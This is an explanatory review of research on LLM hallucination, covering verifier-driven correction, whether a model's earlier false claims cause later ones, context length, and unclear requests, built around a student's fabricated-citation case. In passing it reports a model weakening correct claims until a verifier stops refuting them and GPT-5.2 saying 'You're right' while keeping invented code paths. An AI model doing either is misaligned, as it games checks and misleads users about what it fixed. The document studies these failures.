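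In the cardiology study, 17 of the 49 errors in the final answers came from the correction process. At the end, the verifier was still refuting another 27 claims that were not errors. When repeated versions of a claim are counted once, the process fully corrected 38 of 59 hallucinations and turned 15 of 75 wrongly refuted claims into errors. It therefore did more good than harm, but it introduced about two errors for every five it corrected. In other cases, the model weakened a correct claim until the verifier no longer refuted it.

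Checking the refuted claims with a second model would have helped somewhat. When Masimov and colleagues gave the 606 refuted claims to GPT-5.4, it agreed with the verifier on 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but also on 113 of the 235 claims that matched the guidelines. Acting only on claims that both models refuted would have raised the share of true hallucinations from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 50 that the first verifier caught. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so its checks may have repeated some of the same mistakes.

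### Missing and misleading evidence

The loop depends on evidence that exists, that the search can find and that is correct. If only two papers meet the student's requirements, more searching will not find a third, and the right answer is a shorter list.

A failed search doesn't prove that a paper is invented. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five reference-checking tools, which sometimes misread the references, lacked records or gave inconsistent results. In the experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, 12.5% of database lookups for real medical papers returned nothing. At that rate, a single lookup for each entry in a list of 65 real references and 35 fabricated ones would miss about eight of the real ones, so deleting everything not found would remove those eight along with all 35 fabrications. A second search with different terms would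 probably recover most of the eight, since only 2.1% of the references in that experiment had no successful lookup.

The evidence may also be too short. Fan and colleagues warn that a checker reading only search-result snippets can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a table or footnote further down the source page.

A search can mislead even when it finds a match. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports a paper that is listed in Google Scholar but does not exist, so the student should follow each DOI to the publisher's page before she accepts a reference.

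## Do earlier false statements cause later ones?

People who advise opening a new chat usually assume that the invented papers in the old one make the model more likely to invent others. Shnaidman showed that a false answer can persist after it is withdrawn, but in his experiment the user had argued for that answer. The student needs to know whether a model's own false statement leads it to make new ones.

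On the knowledge account, the model doesn't know a third paper and its training has taught it to guess, so it would invent one in any chat. On the context account, the first invented paper makes the second more likely. Both could be right. A new chat gives the student another attempt, but it improves her odds only if the context account is right.

Earlier false statements can cause some later ones, while others would have occurred anyway. Suppose a model fabricates in 35% of fresh chats and in 50% of chats that already contain an invented paper. A reset then removes the extra 15 percentage points, or 30% of the fabrications, and leaves the other 70%. Most of the dispute is about how large these two shares are.

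### Guessing with nothing false in the context

The main argument for the knowledge account comes from the 2025 paper in which OpenAI defined hallucination and proposed the confidence-threshold instruction. The argument starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it.

The argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random, plausible false ones. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. OpenAI proves that

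share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could write, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold. OpenAI argues that δ is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates. A model that gets 10% of the test wrong will therefore write false statements at least about 20% of the time, even if its training data contained no errors.

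Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. OpenAI estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. References are partly like this, because a model can learn which journals publish research on nurses but can't work out from other papers who wrote a particular one on naps.

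These results apply to a model straight after pretraining. Developers could teach it to say "I don't know" in later training, but OpenAI argues that tests scored by accuracy alone discourage this. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. OpenAI examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

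A model can give a false answer without having made an earlier mistake. When OpenAI asked three chat services for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title in reply to a single question. OpenAI attributes such errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, not to predicting one word at a time from a bad beginning. In its view, the fact that models write word by word matters no more than the fact that people speak that way.

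But the formula gives only a minimum, and a conversation full of false statements could raise the rate above it. OpenAI mentions snowballing only in a list of causes that other researchers have proposed.

### False claims that the model can recognise

The context account goes back to Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wanted to know whether models make false claims that they could have recognised as false, so they wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. A model that got one wrong would have to support its answer with something easy to check:

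| Question | Correct answer | Support for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (All were primes between 1,000 and 20,000.) | Always yes | Factors that don't divide the number |
| Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college? | Always no | A senator who doesn't fit |
| Can one travel between these two cities using the 12 flights listed? | Always no | A flight that isn't on the list |

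ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right on average, and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Both nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is actually 9685. When the researchers asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no. Across the three question sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false in a new session, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

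Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model answering before it reasons. Finding out whether 9677 is prime takes several steps, but the model gives its answer in its first word. That word stays in the context, and the model continues with text that fits it. When asked to reason step by step first, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. When GPT-4 still got a question wrong, however, its reasoning contained a false claim of this kind about 95% of the time.

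Ignorance alone can't easily explain these errors, but the figures for how often models recognised their mistakes may be too high. In the set of primes, the correct reply to every check was "no", since no proposed factor could divide the number. A model that tended to answer "no" would therefore appear to recognise all its mistakes. Checking a given factor is also easier than deciding whether a number is prime.

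The experiment also left out the most direct test of cause: changing the first word to see whether the false factors disappear. It measured how a later false claim supports an earlier one within a single reply. The false court opinions in Mata v. Avianca fit this pattern better than the student's second paper, which replaced the first rather than supporting it.

### Replacing the first error

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran a test of this kind. They put 200 SimpleQA questions to three models: GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B, and the small ALLaM-2-7B. From the 600 replies, they selected 111 that stated a wrong fact and then added at least one claim that built on it. They compared four conditions:

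| Condition | What the model had in front of it |
|---|---|
| A | The question only. This is the original reply, with its wrong fact. |
| B | The question and the reply up to the wrong fact, with the correct fact in its place |
| C | The question again, reworded, with no earlier answer |
| D | The same as B, but with a different wrong fact in its place |

In conditions B and D, the model continued writing from the new fact. Two people who did not know which condition they were reading then counted the later claims that were false or unsupported.

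If later errors are rarer in B than in A, the cause could be the true statement the model now has to build on, or the interruption and the different words it continues from. Comparing only A and B can't separate these explanations. In condition D, the researchers interrupt the reply in the same way but don't supply the truth. The truth of the inserted fact matters if B has fewer later errors than D, and makes no visible difference if the two have equally many.

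Sadi and colleagues fixed three hypotheses before scoring:

| Hypothesis | Result | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct fact lowers the share of replies with a later error by at least 20 points | From 92.5% to 48.1% | Yes |
| Where the correct fact removes every later error, the model knows the answer when asked separately | It gave the right answer in 1 of 50 cases | No |
| The correct fact leaves fewer later errors than a different wrong fact | 54.6% of replies free of later errors with the correct fact, 60.8% with the wrong one | No |

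The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The replies also stayed the same length, so the models didn't avoid errors by writing less.

When asked separately, the models gave the right answer only twice across the 111 questions. This strongly supports the knowledge account for the first error in these replies. It doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who chose questions with supporting claims that the models could check. Sadi and colleagues chose obscure facts, which are closer to the student's request.

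The selection of replies probably exaggerates the fall from 92.5% to 48.1%, which otherwise looks like good evidence for the context account. Sadi and colleagues kept only replies in which more claims had followed the wrong fact, and nearly all of these replies contained later errors. If a model makes a later error in half of its attempts at a question, and we select only the attempts that contain one, later errors will be much less frequent on a second attempt even if nothing has improved. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original errors may have been independent fabrications that the new wording happened to avoid. Putting the same wrong fact back in different words would have shown how much of the fall came from the interruption alone.

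About half of the replies still contained a later error after the researchers inserted the correct fact. Correcting one false statement in a reply therefore does not make the rest reliable, and the student should still check the other details of a reference after correcting one.

In a separate study for the same paper, Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement in a text and asked small models about it. Standard-design models above the smallest size repeated the false statement at least 94% of the time, often when they had answered correctly without the text. This is clear carryover, but the models were partly following the prompt, which included worked examples that told them to answer only from the text.

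### One unsupported claim after another

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked at longer replies, such as biographies and answers to open questions. Claude split each reply into single claims and searched the web for each one. A claim counted as unsupported if the search did not back it up.

Unsupported claims became more common towards the end of a reply. On one set of open questions, the estimated rate for Qwen3-32B rose from 11.1% at the start to about 28% at the end, a relative increase of 153%. For Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, it rose from 38.3% to about 57%, a relative increase of 49%. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable in this respect. In percentage points, however, the two increases are about the same (17 and 19), and the larger model's rate at the end is well below the smaller model's rate at the start.

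He then looked at pairs of neighbouring claims. The relative risk is the chance that a claim is unsupported when the previous one was unsupported, divided by the chance when the previous one was supported. Some topics are harder than others, which would produce a high relative risk even if no claim affected the next. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti used only replies that contained both kinds of claim:

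| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The relative risk rises with model size, mainly because larger models make fewer unsupported claims to begin with. The difference in percentage points, shown in the last column, is more useful to a user and hardly changes from 1.7B upwards. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was about 20 points more likely to be unsupported too.

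The earlier claim may not have caused that difference. A biography may cover someone's well-known career first and their obscure childhood later, and several claims in a row about the childhood could be wrong because it is obscure. This would also explain why replies get worse towards the end. Separating these explanations requires an intervention, which Chakrabarti tried.

### The disagreement variable

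The intervention needs a second, stronger model as a reference. While the smaller model writes, both models give a probability to each possible next token. For a token *x*, Chakrabarti defines their disagreement as

δ(*x*) = log *p*_M(*x*) − log *p*_O(*x*),

where *p*_M is the smaller model's probability and *p*_O the reference model's. The value is positive when the smaller model rates the token more highly than the reference does. (It has nothing to do with the δ in OpenAI's formula.) If we average over the tokens that the smaller model might choose, the mean of δ² splits into two parts:

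mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ.

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias. It is large when the reference model, on average, rates the smaller model's likely choices much lower than the smaller model does. The variance, which he calls decoding risk, is large when the disagreement varies a lot across possible tokens.

Suppose the models are choosing the surname of an author and there are only three candidates:

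| Surname | Smaller model | Reference model | δ | Smaller model after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.33 |
| Patel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Lopez | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.08 |

The mean of δ is 0.50 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.173, so the squared bias is 0.030. The mean of δ² is 0.75 × 0.480 = 0.360, which leaves 0.330 for the variance. Nearly all the disagreement in this example is variance, because the smaller model overrates one name and underrates another.

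The intervention reduces the variance of δ without changing its mean. The last column shows the result of halving the variance. Patel, the name the models agree on, gains at the expense of both other names, even Lopez, which the reference model favors. Chakrabarti designed the change this way so that the reference model would not simply pass on its own answer.

### Does the intervention break a chain?

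Chakrabarti tested six models from three families, applying this change wherever the reference model strongly favoured a token that the smaller model underrated. In the rest of each reply, the share of unsupported claims fell by 35–74%. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The replies were no shorter and made about as many claims. Increasing the variance did not help four of the six models, so the improvement didn't come from just any disturbance.

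But this doesn't show that one false claim caused the next. The software intervened at 16 to 48 of the roughly 256 tokens in each reply, so it could have improved each later claim directly. The reference model also contributed information. In the example above, the name Patel gained only because the reference model's probabilities marked it as the point of agreement.

A second test addresses the question more directly. Chakrabarti found pairs of consecutive unsupported claims and changed the probabilities only in the gap between them. This prevented 21–60% of the second unsupported claims. The test has the same weakness as the repair experiment, because he had selected pairs in which the second claim was unsupported. In the table of neighbouring claims, Qwen3-8B followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time without any intervention. Generating the second claim again might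 therefore have prevented about half of the errors, more than the 33–39% that the intervention prevented for that model.

The work is a preprint by one author, and no person checked Claude's verdicts. Four of the six models contributed only 20 to 23 replies each to the main test, and Chakrabarti chose the best-performing settings for each model after seeing the results. He describes the reductions as an upper limit, since a user with the stronger reference model could ask it the question instead. The results are consistent with the context account but don't establish it.

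### Wrong answers in a long task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence that earlier errors can cause later ones in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. (This is a different Sinha from the one who led the tests on changes of subject.) They gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

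Because one wrong total would normally make every later total wrong, the researchers scored only whether the model had added the right number to its previous total. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, some correct and some wrong, and measured how often it was right in turn 100.

Sinha and colleagues kept the length of the conversation the same, so they could separate the effect of errors from the effect of length. With a history of correct answers, the smaller models did worse in turn 100 than in turn 1, so length alone hurt accuracy somewhat. With more errors in the history, they did worse still. The researchers call this effect of errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model which predicts likely text treats its earlier replies as examples, so a history full of mistakes makes another one likely.

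Larger models were much more accurate over long histories. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history. But they still made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, so their size did not prevent self-conditioning.

With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewarded these models for getting tasks right may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever came before. The models also work out each turn afresh, and their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without a thinking mode, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors, but asking the model to verify its answers did not fully solve the problem.

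The effect may depend on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could keep a reliable count over many turns when each turn only added 1. The researchers attribute the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the running sum requires.

The running-sum task tests arithmetic, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model will invent a paper. The model had all the information it needed for the sum and could find the right answer by reasoning afresh. But a model asked for a third paper on naps may only guess again, even if it reasons afresh.

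### Asking the same question in fresh chats

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe both accounts in one formula. They measure the association between a phrase in the input and a false phrase in the output as

Ψ = log (probability of the false phrase when the input contains the other phrase / its overall probability).

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, mentioning *The Lion King* makes a model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, even when the question is about someone else. If the phrases in a prompt act independently, their associations combine. For example, if a false surname appears in 1% of replies overall, one phrase makes it five times as likely and another doubles that, its probability rises to 10%. Repeated wrong answers raise the probability in the same way. For a rare fact, there may be no phrase strongly associated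 with the right answer, so the model's answer is largely random. Phrases seldom act independently, and Sun and colleagues present this as an intuitive picture, not a proof, but it shows how both accounts can apply to one reply.

A fresh chat removes any effect of the earlier conversation, so the student can find out how much of her problem would remain by making the same request in several unpersonalised temporary chats. In each chat, she pastes the titles of her two real papers, asks for one more, and looks up the paper she gets.

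If the model fabricated 35% of its answers to this question, all five chats would produce false papers only about 0.5% of the time (0.35⁵). Five false papers therefore suggest that the fabrication rate for this question is much higher than 35%, and that another reset will not help. If some of the papers turn out to be real, she has what she wanted.

This gives her only the baseline fabrication rate in fresh chats. To find out whether the old chat made things worse, she would also need repeated replies from the old chat, all generated from the same point so that they don't build on one another. Detecting a small difference takes more replies than a user with a deadline can reasonably collect, so this test is better suited to researchers. If the fabrication rates were 35% in fresh chats and 50% in the old one, she would need about 170 replies of each kind for an 80% chance of a statistically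 significant result.

A model that answers well in a fresh chat may not do so in a conversation that already contains errors. In an experiment reported in *Pigeonholing* (2026), models attempted each problem 50 times independently and again with errors in the context. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on a problem in a clean context was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after ten wrong replies (−0.008). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation after two wrong replies was 0.732. The experiment used reasoning and science questions, and noise can partly explain a low correlation. But the results suggest that some models can fail problems they usually solve when the context contains errors.

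As with the hidden-draft check, agreement between fresh chats doesn't prove that an answer is true. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the answer is 1. Chakrabarti also found that repeated samples disagreed more about the first unsupported claim in a run than about the later ones. Repeated sampling may therefore miss the later errors in a long reply more often than the first.

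## Which part of the conversation does the damage?

A new chat removes the whole earlier conversation at once, so even if it works, the student can't tell what was wrong with the old one. If she knew, she could remove the harmful part and keep the rest. There are four main candidates:

| Possible cause | How it could lead to another false paper | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier replies | The model imitates or builds on the reply with the invented paper | Remove the model's replies and keep the user's messages |
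| False claims by the user | The model accepts something the user got wrong | Go back to before the claim and leave it out |
| The length of the context | The model uses its input less reliably as the input grows | Shorten the context, whatever that removes |
| Requirements the user never made clear | The model guesses what the user wants and guesses wrong | State the whole request clearly, even in the same chat |

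Consolidation in a new chat addresses all four possible causes, so it is good general advice, but its success is poor evidence for any one of them. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the conversation at a time.

### Real conversations with less history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested the first candidate on real conversations. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the 2023 study of self-correction.) The researchers, most of them at MIT and IBM, took 350 conversations of five to ten exchanges from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Four models answered the users' messages from the second one onwards: GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered with five versions of the history:

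| Version | Earlier user messages | Earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | All | All |
| Summaries | All | One sentence for each reply |
| Last exchange | The latest only | The latest only |
| User turns only | All | A placeholder, "[Response provided]" |
| Nothing | None | None |

GPT-5 compared each answer with the one the same model gave from the full history. It chose the better answer, or declared a tie, on quality and on staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with 74 of those on quality. The next table gives the number of models, out of four, that did about as well with less history as with all of it:

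| Version | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3 | 4 |
| Last exchange | 3 | 4 |
| User turns only | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a loose description, because Huang and colleagues allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the margins of error. Even so, removing every reply lowered answer quality for three of the four models, while shortening the replies to a sentence mostly did not.

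Full replies sometimes led a model to repeat a task it had already finished. In one conversation, the user first asked for a function that divides a table of texts into segments, and later for a different function to test a simpler way of splitting text. The model rewrote the first function when it had the full history, but wrote the second when it had summaries instead.

Summaries also made the new answers about 25% shorter, which may itself have helped. Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens, and the judge flagged some of its answers for stopping mid-sentence. Anything that shortened the answers would have reduced that problem, even if the old replies had done no harm.

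In the main experiment, the replies in the history came from the original logs, so other models had written most of them. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better with the replies left out, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with them included. Whether a model benefits from seeing earlier replies therefore depends partly on who wrote them and how good they are.

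The effect of the old replies also depends on what the user asks next. GPT-5 classed 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that anyone could understand without the conversation, and for these the old replies made little difference. They mattered much more for follow-up messages, where GPT-5.2's answers without the old replies won only about 30% of the comparisons.

One WildChat user had nearly the same problem as the student. After asking for citations and references, the user wrote "The second one is not working" and then "This reference is also not good." If the model's earlier replies are removed, nothing in the context shows which references these are. The student's "That paper does not exist" has the same problem, so if she removes the replies, she also has to rewrite her own messages.

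Huang and colleagues tried to automate the choice of when to keep the model's old replies. They trained a classifier on GPT-5.2's results to predict, for each message, whether the judge would prefer the answer written with those replies. Combined with a penalty for long histories, the classifier kept over 99% of the performance achieved by always using the full history, with 87% as many tokens. But its predictions were weak (an F1 score of 0.61), and no single feature of a conversation reliably predicted the judge's choice.

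### A test with right answers

Judges can be wrong about which answer is better, so Huang and colleagues also tested models on 103 of the maths problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. They kept the user's messages in pieces and removed only the model's replies. This restored part of the accuracy that the models had lost, which is good evidence that the replies had caused some of the harm.

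In one problem, John cuts planks from an 80-foot tree. He can use 80% of it, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells them for $1.20 each. The answer is $96. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the height, it assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It used that figure in its next reply, used that reply's result in the one after, and finally answered $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it answered $96.

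Huang and colleagues blame the invented diameter, but it cancels out when one divides the tree's volume by a log's. The model also got the volume wrong, since a cylinder of that size holds about 43.6 cubic feet, and this mistake accounts for most of the error. The invented diameter did harm mainly by leading the model into an unnecessary calculation, which it got wrong. Both the diameter and the wrong volume then stayed in the context as if they were part of the problem.

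### How often old replies spoil new ones

To find out how common such cases are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 WildChat conversations for harm from the model's earlier replies. It found such harm in 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations. The researchers checked some of these by hand.

| What the new reply did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Followed an earlier reply instead of the new instruction | 39 |
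| Reused code that was wrong or unsuitable | 30 |
| Repeated a false fact or treated it as true | 27 |
| Repeated a rambling style of reasoning | 6 |
| Misused an earlier formula | 1 |

(These add up to 103, so the published breakdown is missing one case.)

The 27 factual cases, 3.7% of the replies, are carryover in the strict sense. The student can't use 3.7% as her own risk, because it is a share of all replies, including those in conversations with nothing false to repeat, and her context already contains an invented paper. Her case also doesn't fit the category, which covers repeated facts, because the model gave her a new false paper instead of repeating the old one.

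In some of the cases, a correction only partly worked. GPT-5.2 wrote chart-drawing code that loaded parts of a software library from locations that don't exist. The user objected and pasted in the proper way to call the library. GPT-5.2 replied "You're right" and changed the function names, but kept the invented locations. With its earlier replies removed from the conversation, it gave the correct locations.

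A case with a misattributed paper is less clear. A user discussed an American car scrappage scheme with GPT-5.2, gave it a link to a study by Mian and Sufi, and asked for a summary. GPT-5.2 attributed the study to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who had written a different one. Huang and colleagues think the model's first reply had probably drawn on that other paper, but the excerpt they print from the reply doesn't include that paper's authors, so the model may have produced the wrong names without drawing on it. Without its earlier replies, GPT-5.2 named no authors, which avoided the error but doesn't show that it knew who wrote the study.

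### Replacing the replies with unrelated text

Removing the replies also shortens the context, so Huang and colleagues tried to keep the length the same. They took the 96 cases in the three largest categories and replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of equal length, using random Python code for the code cases and random Wikipedia passages for the others. They left the user's messages unchanged. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the same judge looked for the same kinds of harm.

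It found none in the 96 new replies. In one of them, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "unrelated garbage text", treating the filler as its own output. Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of the old replies does more harm than the length of the context.

Some of the errors would have disappeared by chance, because a model that answers twice doesn't always make the same mistake. A second attempt with the original history would have measured this, but the researchers don't report one. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole result. If each error had even a 5% chance of recurring, the probability that all 96 would disappear would be below 1%.

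A bigger problem is that they asked the judge to flag a reply only if content from the model's earlier replies had harmed it. Replacing those earlier replies with random encyclopedia text left hardly anything to carry over, so a result near zero was almost certain. The judge had no reason to count new errors caused by the length of the context, so the test can't show that length is harmless. It does show that these particular errors came from the old replies.

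Replacing the replies with filler also removed their useful content. A new answer could be free of carryover and still be worse, for example because the conversation no longer identified the code the user wanted fixed. Scoring the new answers for correctness would have shown whether the change helped the user.

### False claims from the user

The same judge had no instruction to look for harm from the user's own mistakes, so the study doesn't establish whether those mistakes, the second candidate, do damage. Other experiments show that they can, even without earlier replies from the model. In the medical study by Omar and colleagues, for example, models often elaborated on an invented detail in a single prompt. Shnaidman showed that a user's false claim can keep affecting a model's answers after the user withdraws it, but his design can't show how much the model's agreement adds to the effect.

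The student's first request asked for three papers, which suggests that at least three exist, though she claimed nothing false about naps or nurses. If she removes only the model's replies, that suggestion stays in the context. Changing the request to "up to three" papers removes it.

### Length on its own

The best-known evidence against long contexts is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models. Chroma works on retrieval software, which selects relevant text for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In one experiment, the models answered 306 questions about a chat history, using either the full history (about 113,000 tokens, or roughly 85,000 words) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the model families did better with the short version. Letting the models reason at length improved results with both versions, but a gap remained.

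The full histories contained distracting material as well as more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. In another experiment, Chroma hid the answer to a question in a long text and added sentences on the same topic that didn't answer it. When the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, for example, one added sentence gave advice from a college professor. One such sentence lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. An invented paper on naps is this kind of distraction, since it fits the student's topic but doesn't answer her question.

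Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often responded that they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. Much of the Claude models' drop on long chat histories came from these abstentions. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 responded that the chat did not contain two dates that were there. A long context can therefore reduce the number of correct answers without producing more fabrications.

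Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came closer to isolating length. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens in between. They also asked the models to recite the facts, to check that they could still find them. With essays as the inserted text, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the material word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt.

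Performance also fell when Du and colleagues inserted only blank space, and even when they blocked the model from reading the inserted text. In the second case, only the distance between the facts and the question had changed.

Blank space affected commercial models unevenly. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's maths score fell from 87.8 to 80.8, but Gemini's rose by 6.2 points. Claude 3.5's score on multiple-choice questions fell by 67.6 points, which seems unlikely to be typical. The published results for Claude are also identical on two unrelated tasks, so one row may be a copying error.

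Both studies measured whether models completed a task, and neither inserted a model's own false answer into the conversation history. They don't contradict the filler test, because that test counted only errors that came from earlier replies. In the running-sum experiment described earlier, both length and errors did harm.

For the student, length is the least likely of the four causes. Her conversation is a few hundred words long, and the smallest insertion Du and colleagues tried on the commercial models was 7,500 tokens, or more than 5,000 words. Length becomes a more likely cause if she pastes in several full papers. Du and colleagues suggest having the model recite the relevant passages, then putting only those passages and the question in a new prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results on one set of long-context tasks by up to 4%.

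### When the request is unclear

Liu and colleagues blame the fourth candidate. They think models get lost in long conversations because people give their requirements in fragments that can be read in several ways. They see answering early as a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful answers and discourages evasive ones. The model guesses what a typical user would want, and when the actual user adds a detail without commenting on the guess, the model treats this as approval.

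They divide the model's task into two steps, working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*).

Here *C* is the conversation, *R* is the reply, and the sum covers every intention *I* that the user might have. Suppose a model completes 95% of the tasks it understands and none of the others. If it understands what the user wants in 60% of conversations, it succeeds in 57% of all conversations. A more capable model might raise the 95%, but Liu and colleagues argue that it can't raise the 60%, because the user has left out the information it would need.

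To supply that information, they add a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant:

1. They collect tasks on which the assistant failed in a conversation but succeeded with a single complete prompt, using five examples for each type of task.
2. A model compares the two versions and writes a few rules for working out what this user means.
3. The mediator reads the new conversation with those rules and rewrites it as one complete request.
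4. The assistant answers that request.

They tested this on four tasks from the study by Laban and colleagues, with five runs for each problem. The average scores were:

| Model | Complete request | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

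(The paper prints an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the complete request, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Simpler ways of reminding the model helped much less. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the average only from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, a tool that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had the facts but did not infer how the user wanted to apply them.

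Their claim about individual users is less well supported. They acknowledge that the simulated users in this benchmark behave much alike, so the mediator never had to tell two people's habits apart. Their argument about missing information also doesn't fit the test well, because the user has supplied every requirement by the last message.

### How far the two explanations conflict

The mediator clarifies the request and also removes the old replies. One of its rules was to collect the details "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore the AI's responses. The assistant then receives only the rewritten request, so its higher scores support Huang and colleagues' explanation as much as Liu and colleagues' own.

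The formula can't show which part of the conversation does the damage either, because it rests on the assumption that once the model has identified what the user wants, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the reply. That assumption is false if old replies do harm of their own.

The explanations do differ in what they predict when only one of the two things changes. If unclear requirements are the whole problem, a clear restatement should fix it even with the old replies in place. If the old replies are the whole problem, removing them should be enough, even if the user's messages stay in fragments. Earlier experiments cover all four combinations. The scores are GPT-4o-mini's averages from the study by Laban and colleagues:

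| | Requirements in pieces | Requirements stated together |
|---|---|---|
| Old replies kept | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| Old replies removed | Partial recovery (other models, maths only) | 84.4 |

Neither change was enough alone. Restating the requirements together raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 16 points, and also removing the earlier conversation raised it by another 18. These gains are hard to explain by a single cause, although the split between them is approximate, because restating the requirements also moved them to the end of the context, and removing the conversation also shortened the context.

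A maths problem from Huang and colleagues shows how the two causes can work together. The user asked how much tea there was at the start of a party, given that 10 quarts were left and four students drank 1.5 quarts each. GPT-5.2 answered 4 gallons. The user then added, "16 students each drank 2 quarts of tea", which could be a correction or a second group of students. When its old answer was in the context, GPT-5.2 treated the message as a correction and arrived at 10.5 gallons. Without that answer, it counted both groups and got 12, which is right. The user's words were the same both times, so their ambiguity alone didn't cause the error. But if the user had written "another 16 students", the old answer would probably have done no harm.

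The student's first request was clear, but her objection, "That paper does not exist," could have meant that she wanted the paper deleted or that she wanted another one, and the model offered another one. If two papers were enough for her, she could have written "Delete it and do not replace it" and kept the rest of the chat. If she wanted a third, the model's response matched her request, and her wording was not the problem.

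## What is lost when the conversation is removed or summarised?

A new chat removes the student's two real references along with the false ones. In a longer conversation she could also lose corrections she had made, limits she had mentioned once, decisions and the reasons for them, and search results. Copying all this by hand is tedious, and it's easy to miss something.

A summary written by a model takes less work but can do more harm. Suppose the model had told her in the old chat that naps cut medication errors by 30%, citing one of the invented papers. A summary might keep only "Naps cut medication errors by 30%" and drop the reference that could have exposed the claim as false. She would then be worse off than with either the full conversation or an empty chat.

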